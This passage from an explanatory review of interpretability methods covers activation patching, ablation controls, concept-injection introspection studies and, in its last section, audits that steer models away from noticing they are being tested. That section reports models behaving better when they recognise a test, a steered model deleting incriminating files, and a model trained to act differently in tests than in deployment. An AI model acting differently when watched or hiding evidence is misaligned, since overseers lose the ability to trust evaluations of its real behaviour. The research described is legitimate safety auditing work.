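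The direction of the patch matters as well. If the answer requires two components together, restoring one of them in the corrupted run does nothing, although breaking either one in the clean run destroys the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, and breaking only one does nothing. A patched component may work only with another, so *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the Eiffel Tower experiment to non-experts, goes too far when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere. Backup heads can also hide a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these heads replaced about 70% of the lost effect.

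An older method, introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022, corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the apparent importance of a group of middle layers peaked two to five times higher with noise than with swaps.

They found signs that noise disrupts more than the model's knowledge of the subject. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the correct name in sentences about giving someone an object, and normally place 58% of their attention on it. With noise, these heads place 26% on the correct name and 21% on the wrong one. Restoring an earlier group of heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

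Noise may also leave part of the subject readable. In Li and Janson's experiments on factual recall, GPT-2-XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6% normally, 12.3% with a noisy subject and 8.7% with a constant in place of the subject. They trained the constant to let the model recover as well as possible when they restored a component. With the constant, restoring five neighbouring attention layers recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Restoring a group of apparently unimportant layers recovered 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore showed more clearly where the model retrieves the fact.

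### Controls for removing information

Like steering, ablation needs controls, because removing almost anything harms a model somewhat. In an early example, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses grammatical information. They trained simple classifiers to read a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the classifiers used, and repeated this until no classifier did much better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

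| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Parts of speech clearly mattered, since the random control accounts for only 4.5 of the 32.2 points lost. Elazar and colleagues also concluded that BERT relies on grammatical relations, but the control accounts for 81.8 of the 87.1 points lost in that test. Nearly all of that loss was nonspecific, because the procedure removed almost all of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations.

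When the same experiment was run with the predicted words hidden from the model, the procedure removed 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than BERT's activations have. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.67%, and the random control gave the same figure. With no information left in the activation, BERT had to make the same default prediction everywhere, which was correct 4.67% of the time.

Elazar and colleagues added a second control, in which they gave the model the correct labels for the missing property and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy to 97.3% for parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the removal had also taken out other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) supports this concern, reporting that random removal hurt performance more than the original method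 did in two of three cases. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, did not have this problem.

Even a good random control can be too lenient. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified circuits for six tasks in five models. A circuit is a small set of components that seems responsible for a task. Zeroing a task's circuit usually hurt accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, but zeroing another task's circuit hurt almost as much. The average gap between zeroing the task's own circuit and zeroing another task's was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

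The circuits shared many MLP blocks that the models need for almost everything. Comparing one task's circuit with another's revealed this overlap. Similarly, comparing with an unrelated-contrast vector can reveal a nonspecific steering effect that random directions miss. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead of zeros as replacement values.

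### Right answers by unnatural routes

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their normal distribution. They call such a shift harmless if it has no effect on later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, although which shifts do harm depends on the claim being tested.

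Their toy example sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural input. The researchers take the class-B activation [0, 0, 1, 0] and add the difference between the class averages, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. This gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5], for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now answers A, and its entire score comes from a unit that no real class-A input activates. Averages can cause this because the average of two real activations may resemble neither.

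Grant and colleagues demonstrated hidden pathways only in artificial examples like this one. To study them in language models, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways that were silent on every test prompt in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then switched the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. Distance from normal activations was a poor sign of this dependence. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 (0.5 is chance) at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, so those interventions were, if anything, closer to normal than the others.

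Liu and Chen propose checking the later layers instead. They repeat the intervention while keeping each later neuron within its usual range for that answer, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. The test's score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, it was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

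In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search method from using the directions most likely to carry the real mechanism. Hidden pathways therefore seem rare under ordinary interventions, although the test cannot detect all of them.

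These results count against simple distance thresholds. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from normal activations exceeds 2. This distance measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution, an ordinary activation is about √1,000, or 32, from the centre, so the threshold, taken literally, would flag nearly every activation.

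A realistic replacement still doesn't guarantee that a measured effect holds when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this. If y is the logit difference, A and B are two components' ordinary outputs, and A′ and B′ are their replacements, the test requires four runs:

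change in B's effect = [y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)]

In the median run, the change for two connected heads in GPT-2 small was only 2.62% of the typical effect. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### Matching the replacement to the claim

The best replacement depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

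| Claim | Replacement | What to compare or report |
|---|---|---|
| The component distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum | Activation from the matched prompt, patched in both directions | Logit difference averaged over both landmarks, and each city's own probability |
| The task needs information from this component | Optimised constant, fitted on prompts with balanced answers, with the average as a cheaper check | Random components of the same type and number, and another task's components |
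| The model uses a property such as part of speech | Mean projection or LEACE | Removal of equally many random directions |
| Deleting the component from the model would do harm | Zero | Deletion of other components of the same size |
| One component's effect holds when another changes | Activations from other prompts in both components | All four combinations |
| Without the component, the model falls back on its prior | Several of these replacements | The tokens that gain probability under each one |

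Testing the last claim requires several replacements, because each can introduce its own default. If "the" gains probability with the average, the optimised constant and activations from many unrelated prompts, the model itself is the likely source. If it gains probability only with zeros, the loss of the activations' constant part is a better explanation. If "Rome" appears only after a patch from the Colosseum prompt, the answer came from the patch.

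## A worked case in which models name an injected concept

In concept injection, a researcher adds a concept's steering vector to the residual stream, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The model has a default answer to each part of the question, "no" for the first and perhaps some familiar word for the second, and the vector can change either one. So a model that answers yes and names the concept may not be reporting on its own internal state, even though it seems to be.

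### The original experiment

Lindsey (2026) designed the test and ran it on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Each vector was the model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" minus its average activations for 100 other words. The model was first told that the researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

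A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, the model answered yes and named the right concept, and it mentioned the concept only after claiming to have noticed a thought. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one such reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state and then remarked that this was odd.

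At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without injection, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Injecting the same vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey also tested whether the model says yes only because doing so lets it talk about bread. When the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

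Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main experiment. Even then, the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. For both random and reversed vectors, the model named words with no obvious pattern, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects the model made these words up, although it may still have detected the injection.

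A reversed vector that works as well as the original usually indicates a nonspecific effect, but here it doesn't count against the hypothesis, because a model that can notice disturbances should notice them in many directions. Random vectors are therefore a good control for the word the model names but a poor one for its claim to have noticed something. Testing that claim requires asking a different question while injecting the same vector.

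### Hundreds of concepts and mostly apples

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added 771 nouns to Lindsey's 50 concepts and injected each of the 821 at many layers and strengths, which took nearly 88,000 trials. In the trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), neither model claimed to detect a thought. With so few trials, true false-positive rates of up to about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama could have produced the same result.

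With injection, the detection rate among coherent replies varied by layer, from 3.6% to 53.9% in Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% in Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of replies at any layer in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The word makes up only 0.003% of the words in a standard frequency count, so these guesses do not simply follow the token-frequency distribution. Neither "apple" nor "dog" was among the 821 concepts. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Llama's wrong guesses showed the same pattern and were also more common words than the injected concepts.

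Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. They argue that if a model had partial information about "bread", its errors should be related to bread. The grading weakens this argument. The judge accepted any related word as correct, such as "cold" for "snow", so the wrong guesses were unrelated by definition. Even with this generous grading, fewer than half of the detections came with a correct answer at most layers, so the models usually had little usable information about the concept.

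### Why "apple" is more than a favourite word

Qwen tends to answer "apple" to "Name a word", but when the researchers gave it the injection prompt without injecting anything, the probability of "apple" was at most 0.014% at any layer. They measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens those activations favour. Asking "What word are you thinking of?" didn't favour "apple" either. The answer to "Name a word" seems to support a simple explanation, that injection disturbs the model and it falls back on the word it finds most likely, but the other two results weigh against it.

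The simple explanation fits Llama even less well. Its top answer to "Name a word" is "Cloud", but its most common wrong guess is still "apple". Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering itself may create conditions that favour "apple", but leave the cause open.

The check may also have measured the default in the wrong place. It appears to use the first token of the reply, where the model would normally write "No" or "I". The relevant default is the word an unsteered model would write after an opening such as "I detect an injected thought about". An experimenter could insert this opening into the reply and read the next-token probabilities. If "apple" had a probability of 60% there, injection would only have to change "no" to "yes" for the model to name "apple" most of the time. If the probability were 1%, injection would have to favour "apple" in some other way.

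"Apple" sometimes appears without any injection. Lindsey also tested a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. It sometimes claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected, most often naming "apple" and "elephant". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that labelling the question "Trial 30" reliably made Google's Gemma 3 27B report apples. They used only trial numbers from 1 to 10, for which the model gave no false positives.

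There is also some evidence that injection itself promotes fruit. Qwen normally answered "no" to one of the unrelated questions, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" With injection, it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time, although the injected concepts were words such as "effect", "statement" and "editor". The share of wrong guesses that were apples also varied with the injection layer and strength, exceeding 85% at layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 to 6. All the vectors were made by subtracting a baseline, which could have given them a shared component that contributes to the effect. The default in these experiments therefore depends on the conversation and perhaps on the injection itself, so a single unsteered prompt such as "Name a word" cannot measure it.

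### Does injection simply make models say yes?

The fruit question was one of 20 plain questions that Lederman and Mahowald used to look for a general bias towards "yes". They asked each model every question 750 times with injection. Among the questions a model answered "no" without injection, only one per model exceeded a "yes" rate of 3% with injection. For Llama, that question was whether snakes have eyelids, which it answered "yes" 11.2% of the time.

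However, counting replies to plain questions can miss a bias. Suppose injection adds 5 to the log-odds of "yes" for every question. This would raise a 1% chance of "yes" to 60%, but a one-in-a-million chance to only 0.015%. The same bias would therefore produce many claims of injected thoughts and almost no claims that humans can breathe underwater.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) therefore compares logits instead of replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" about as much for factual questions as for the question about injected thoughts. The paper concludes that the bias explains the whole effect in this small model, but notes that larger models may differ.

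In the two larger models, however, Lederman and Mahowald found that injection usually lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" or left it unchanged for the plain questions. For the question about injected thoughts, the ratio rose in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model finally answered "no". A uniform push towards "yes" cannot explain both results.

But a bias might affect only questions that resemble the injection prompt. To test this, they kept the prompt's structure and changed its subject. One version told Qwen that the researcher could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so in half of the trials, but they actually injected ordinary concepts. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it could feel hands 29% of the time. Another version asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always answered no without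 injection, but with injection at the same layer and strength, it answered yes in 16.3% of coherent replies.

Averaged over strengths, Qwen's detection rate for injected thoughts at layer 30 was 53.9%, about 25 percentage points above its rate on the hands question. Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as a sign of some genuine access to internal states. They also observe that the model agrees more readily with plausible claims. This could produce the difference by itself, since researchers can inject vectors into a model but cannot give it hands.

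A fairer control would ask about something equally plausible that the model has no way of knowing. In one such control, each model read a transcript of the experiment with another model and was asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into that other model. At many layers, the steered models reported an injection in the other model about as often as in themselves, so their reports about themselves at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

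At other layers, especially the earlier ones, Qwen reported thoughts in itself much more often than in the other model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they rewrote the question about Qwen itself as a long prompt with a transcript, Qwen's detection rate for itself at the early layers fell to a level similar to its rate for the other model. They now attribute the difference to prompt length.

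The researchers then tried a short prompt about another speaker called "Chat". Qwen's reports about Chat became much more common, though they often remained significantly rarer than its reports about itself. This difference gives some support to direct access, but the researchers have less confidence in it because the results depend so heavily on wording. They still conclude that the models can introspect, because at some layers the detection rate exceeds the rate in every control.

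In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the researchers injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model for its location rather than a yes-or-no answer. They chose tokens for which the model had no strong preference without injection, which largely removed the default answer. All three models beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, even when the researchers shuffled the position labels. Accuracy was low when they wrote the concept's word at that position instead of injecting the concept, so the models were not just picking out an odd word.

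### Separating noticing from naming

Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether the same process produces the "yes" and the name. In a priming experiment, they replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread". Without injection, the models still never claimed to detect a thought. With injection, priming helped them name the concept more than it helped them detect it. The table shows the layers where each effect was largest in percentage points.

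| Model and result | After "Ok" | After the concept's name | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen detects a thought (layer 75) | 22.7% | 34.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen names the concept (layer 35) | 6.1% | 23.8% | 1.57 |
| Llama detects a thought (layer 40) | 28.7% | 36.5% | 0.36 |
| Llama names the concept (layer 40) | 8.1% | 17.4% | 0.87 |

This fits their view that models notice a disturbance and then look for a plausible word. It also fits the more ordinary explanation that the word "Bread" in the conversation makes "bread" a more likely guess. Priming with one concept and injecting another would show how much the injection contributes. If the model still named the primed word just as often, the extra correct answers would have come from copying that word.

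In another experiment, they injected the concept only while Qwen read the prompt. Detection rates hardly changed, but at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the right concept significantly less often than when steering continued through the reply. At these layers, many correct mentions must therefore come from steering during the reply, which pushes the model to write the word whether or not it has recognized anything.

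At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so whatever allowed Qwen to name it was already present when it finished reading the prompt. These layers include the ones with the strongest evidence for introspection, where Qwen's reports about itself most exceeded its reports about another model, and the experiment separates noticing from naming least clearly there.

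The timing of the guesses fits the idea that the vector has to overcome a default answer. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the researchers injected the vector at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35. When a judge model read the replies word by word, detection usually became clear first, often at the first token, followed by wrong guesses and then correct ones. But a reply that already contains "apple" is unlikely to go on to name something else, so correct guesses may be late partly because they occur only in replies that didn't give an early answer.

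Lederman and Mahowald compare this behaviour to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. On that account, people can tell that something has happened in their minds but often make up an explanation afterwards.

### Choosing the concept from a list

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, give evidence that more information about the concept survives. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then switched the steering off and asked about the injection. The model could still access its stored activations from the first part through attention, but the visible text was the same whichever concept was injected.

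When the model had no background information, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included an explanation of how a language model could introspect, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. As in the larger models, the logit lens showed a much stronger signal for "yes" in earlier layers, and this signal faded just before the output.

Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. This control is lenient because it matches only the vectors' length. Answers to obvious questions also barely moved, but answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. This suggests that injection changes answers the model is unsure of.

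To find out whether the model knew which concept it was, they gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and read the probability of each number at layer 62 of 64. They shuffled the list several times so that a preference for one number would not matter. The result is a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model chose each concept for each concept they injected. They summarize it with

lift = probability of choosing a concept when it is injected / average probability of choosing it

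A lift of 1 means that injecting the concept makes no difference. The average in the denominator covers all nine injections, including the concept's own. Leaving out its own injection gives the probability that the model chooses the concept when the researchers injected a different one. The table shows the results for the prompt with the explanation. The fourth and last columns follow from the published figures.

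| Concept | Chosen when injected | Average over all nine | Chosen when another was injected | Lift | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 35.9% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 24.1% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 0.6 | −0.7 |
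| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 | about 0 |

The model almost always chose "programming" when the researchers injected it, but also chose it about a third of the time when they injected something else. When they injected "cats" or "bread", the model mostly chose "programming" or "truth". These two words act as defaults here, much like "apple" in the larger Qwen model, although training on code is an obvious reason for this model to favor "programming".

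Lift corrects for such defaults but overcorrects for the strongest one, "programming". Its average is 43.0%, and a probability cannot exceed 100%, so its lift cannot exceed 1 / 0.43, or 2.3, which it has reached. In log-odds, injecting "programming" has a larger effect than injecting "love", even though the lift for "love" is more than three times as high. The exact size of the "programming" effect is uncertain because the probability is so close to 100%, but it would still be 5.2 if the model had been right only 99% of the time.

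*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which applies concept injection to models that also process images, uses a simpler correction. The researchers check each word the model names against both the injected concept and an unrelated one. The matches with the unrelated concept show how many correct answers to expect by chance.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also calculate the mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts, which measures how much the choice reveals about the injection. A model that always chose "programming" would score 0 bits, and one that always chose correctly would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With the prompt in the table, the model scored 1.05 bits. With the best of 24 prompts, it scored 1.66 bits and chose "death" correctly 89% of the time, compared with 5.9% in the table. A default answer alone cannot produce these scores, so information about the injected concept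 persists after steering stops.

### Recognizing a concept or just finding it likelier

The dispute is over whether the model recognizes this information as something unusual in its own state. Lindsey describes how a model could name a concept without this recognition. If a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and pushes it towards the word "love", it may begin with "I am thinking about", as any reply might, and then write "love" because the push has made that word the most likely. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that the confusion matrix shows that the effects of steering persist, but not that the model is aware of them.

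Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that their model answers with a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to write "love" does not make it write "7", even if love is the seventh item. But they accept that the injected concept could persist without the model recognizing it. The lingering activation might make one item on the list stand out, and the model would then choose that item's number.

An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping everything else the same but asking which of the nine concepts would make the best essay subject. If injecting "love" made the model choose love just as often, the original answers would show that the concept had become more prominent, not that the model had identified it as injected.

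Other results also suggest that prominence explains a good deal. The smaller Qwen model did best when the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, a question it could answer without any information about an injection. It detected the change about as well when they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they told it the truth. Its yes-or-no answers were at chance on the prompts that gave the highest mutual information, so the model could carry information about a concept without reporting an injection. Across all 24 prompts, detection and identification tended to improve together in this model (a correlation of 0.68), but there was no significant correlation in the two larger models.

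Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, made the task harder by adding another possible cause. They told the models that they would inject a thought in a third of trials, manipulate the prompt to make the model talk about a word in another third, and do nothing in the rest. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that models able to detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the text. This suggests that the models detect anomalies in general. It doesn't prove that they have no access to their internal states, because changing the text also changes those states, and a model could notice the change but mistake its source.

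### How injection overcomes a default "no"

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials for each. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It did well with concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, but missed abstract ones such as irony and plain objects such as pillows. Claude Opus 4.1 had instead done best with abstract nouns, so the pattern does not hold across models.

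They traced much of the detection to two groups of features. One group, which they call gates, is in the later layers and promotes the answer "no". These features are also active in ordinary text just before phrases such as "oh no" or a negative answer to a question. The other group, the evidence carriers, is in the layers just after the injection, where it responds to injected vectors and suppresses the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geological terms, while others respond to surprise or a change of topic.

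When the researchers restored as many as 200 gates to their values without injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from steered runs into unsteered ones, the model claimed to detect thoughts up to 25.1% of the time, even with no concept vector present. Changing the features that most promote "yes" had almost no effect. Injection therefore works mainly by suppressing the model's default answer of "no".

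This mechanism is largely independent of the concept, as Lederman and Mahowald would expect. When the researchers made the model begin by claiming a detection, resetting the gates reduced its success rate at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. In 23.3% of the tested pairs of well-detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two vectors and the exact opposite of that difference, so a single direction towards "yes" cannot explain detection.

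A simpler bias may still contribute. The average difference between the vectors that the model detected and those it didn't points towards confident, factual text and away from uncertainty. When the researchers steered with this difference, the model's ordinary replies became more assertive and less cautious. Detection depended both on the part of a vector that lies along this difference and on the rest of the vector. Replacing the first part of a well-detected vector with the corresponding part of a poorly detected one lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, while replacing the rest lowered it to 44.4%.

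Models learn the default "no" after pretraining. Lindsey found that base models often claimed to detect thoughts without injection and that none did better with it. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought 42.3% of the time without injection and 39.5% to 41.7% of the time with it, at strengths of up to 4. Macar and colleagues then tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. The model still gave many false positives after supervised training on example replies. These disappeared only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. At this stage, the model also began to report thoughts 9.8 percentage points more often with injection than without it. When the researchers repeated this training but randomly swapped the better and worse replies, the difference was 0.6 points,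 within the margin of error.

The absence of false positives in chat models is therefore partly a trained habit of denial. Injection may merely disrupt this habit and return the model to its pretraining prior. Gemma's results give some support to this explanation, since the chat model's average detection rate of 38.2% is close to the base model's 42.3%. But a simple return to the base model's answers should produce similar rates for all concepts that disturb the model equally, and the rates ranged from 0% to 100% across concepts.

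Weakening the model's tendency to refuse did not restore the base model's behaviour either. Macar and colleagues ablated a direction associated with refusals while injecting concepts at half the usual strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%, still far below the base model's rate. Ablating a random direction gave no comparable improvement. A more direct test would be to inject the same concepts while asking the chat model whether it can feel hands, and to record the gates. If the gates switched off as much as they do for the question about injected thoughts, the model would have lost a general habit of saying no.

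## A worked case in which models are steered away from noticing a test

Developers look for dangerous behaviour by placing a model in invented situations, such as an office job in which it could delete evidence of its own misconduct. A model that recognizes the test may behave well for that reason alone. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and OpenAI says that such awareness has affected the results of alignment tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a tool that makes such tests look more like real use.

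Auditors can also leave the test unchanged and steer the model away from the idea that it is being tested. If misbehaviour then rises, they infer that some of the good behaviour depended on awareness of the test and that the model might behave worse in real use. This inference only works if steering changes nothing else that affects behaviour. But steering strong enough to suppress awareness could also reduce the model's caution or impair its reasoning. It could even weaken the assistant character so much that the model continues the scenario as if writing a thriller, in which case the misbehaviour would come from the pretraining prior.

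### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes an experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features related to fakery, fiction or testing, such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" paired with "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time at every token, then counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it misbehaved. Their main test used honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave.

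| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misbehaves, no steering | Misbehaves with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Even with the most effective vector, it misbehaved slightly less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without steering.

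As controls, the researchers used ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. These reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic takes this as evidence against the idea that any sufficiently strong steering makes the model misbehave. The controls are less informative about the four vectors from prompts, because the researchers did not match those vectors and the controls in length. With only ten controls, the p-value for any one vector also cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

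Finding no misbehaviour in 100 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Eight or nine cases therefore stand out from a control with none, but most of the vectors produced five or fewer. The researchers also made two choices that can exaggerate an effect. They adjusted the steering strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without seriously degrading the text, and they excluded replies that a classifier judged incoherent.

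One example shows how hard the results are to interpret. In a scenario with incriminating files, the unsteered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the contrast between testing and conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that unspoken awareness of the test may have contributed to the original refusal, but also that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning or put it into a mode where it does whatever is natural in the scenario. This last explanation closely resembles a fallback to the pretraining prior, since story characters with evidence to hide usually hide it when no one is watching.

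Anthropic also acknowledges that the vectors might mix awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct. Even if awareness improves the model's behaviour, this need not involve deception, because noticing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles.

Some evidence from the same audit does not depend on steering. The researchers took 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model and found that, among replies that did not mention a test, four of the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. A disturbance from steering cannot explain this result, but scenarios that look especially fake may also differ in how tempting the misbehaviour is.

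### A model with known test behaviour

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it were convinced that a scenario was real, so auditors cannot check whether steering reproduces that behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues created a case where they could check. They continued a model's pretraining on documents that described it as using type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a program handles) in Python code during tests but not in real use. Further training strengthened this habit.

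The steering vector came from the model as it was before this training, so it could not contain the new link between tests and type hints. Adding the vector during a test made the model write code as if it were in real use. A general loosening of the model's ethics cannot explain this, because type hints have nothing to do with ethics.

A return to the prior is harder to rule out. Plenty of ordinary Python code has no type hints, and the model had only recently learned to add them during tests, so any disturbance that damaged this new habit might produce the same code as successful steering. Steering in the opposite direction is a better test, because a return to the prior should not make the model add type hints in real use. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the project's steering worked in both directions on models trained to behave differently during tests, which favours a specific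 effect on test awareness.

### Stricter controls in later audits

Anthropic used prompts from Hua and colleagues in its next experiment. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes adding steering vectors at the middle layer, each a quarter as long as the average activation, again with random SAE features as controls. One test was an automated audit, in which another model invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test. Suppressing awareness of being tested modestly raised misbehaviour in these audits. Suppressing random features also raised it, but by less. Anthropic concluded that some of the effect, but probably not all, came from pushing the model into unfamiliar states.

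On tests of deception and sycophancy, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the awareness vectors did, and some awareness vectors improved the model's behaviour. Some awareness vectors slightly increased blackmail, while random features did not.

Hua suggested steering at several layers and trying to eliminate all mentions of tests. A reader objected that steering might make a model less willing to say controversial things, or less aware of what is influencing it, so that it stops mentioning tests while its awareness of them still affects its actions. A drop in mentions is therefore weak evidence that the model is less aware of being tested.

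For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers steered at every layer with a lower strength and replaced the random features with control vectors built from unrelated contrasts, using pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In the automated audits, the awareness vector that contrasted testing with conversation caused a moderate rise in misbehaviour. The other three awareness vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

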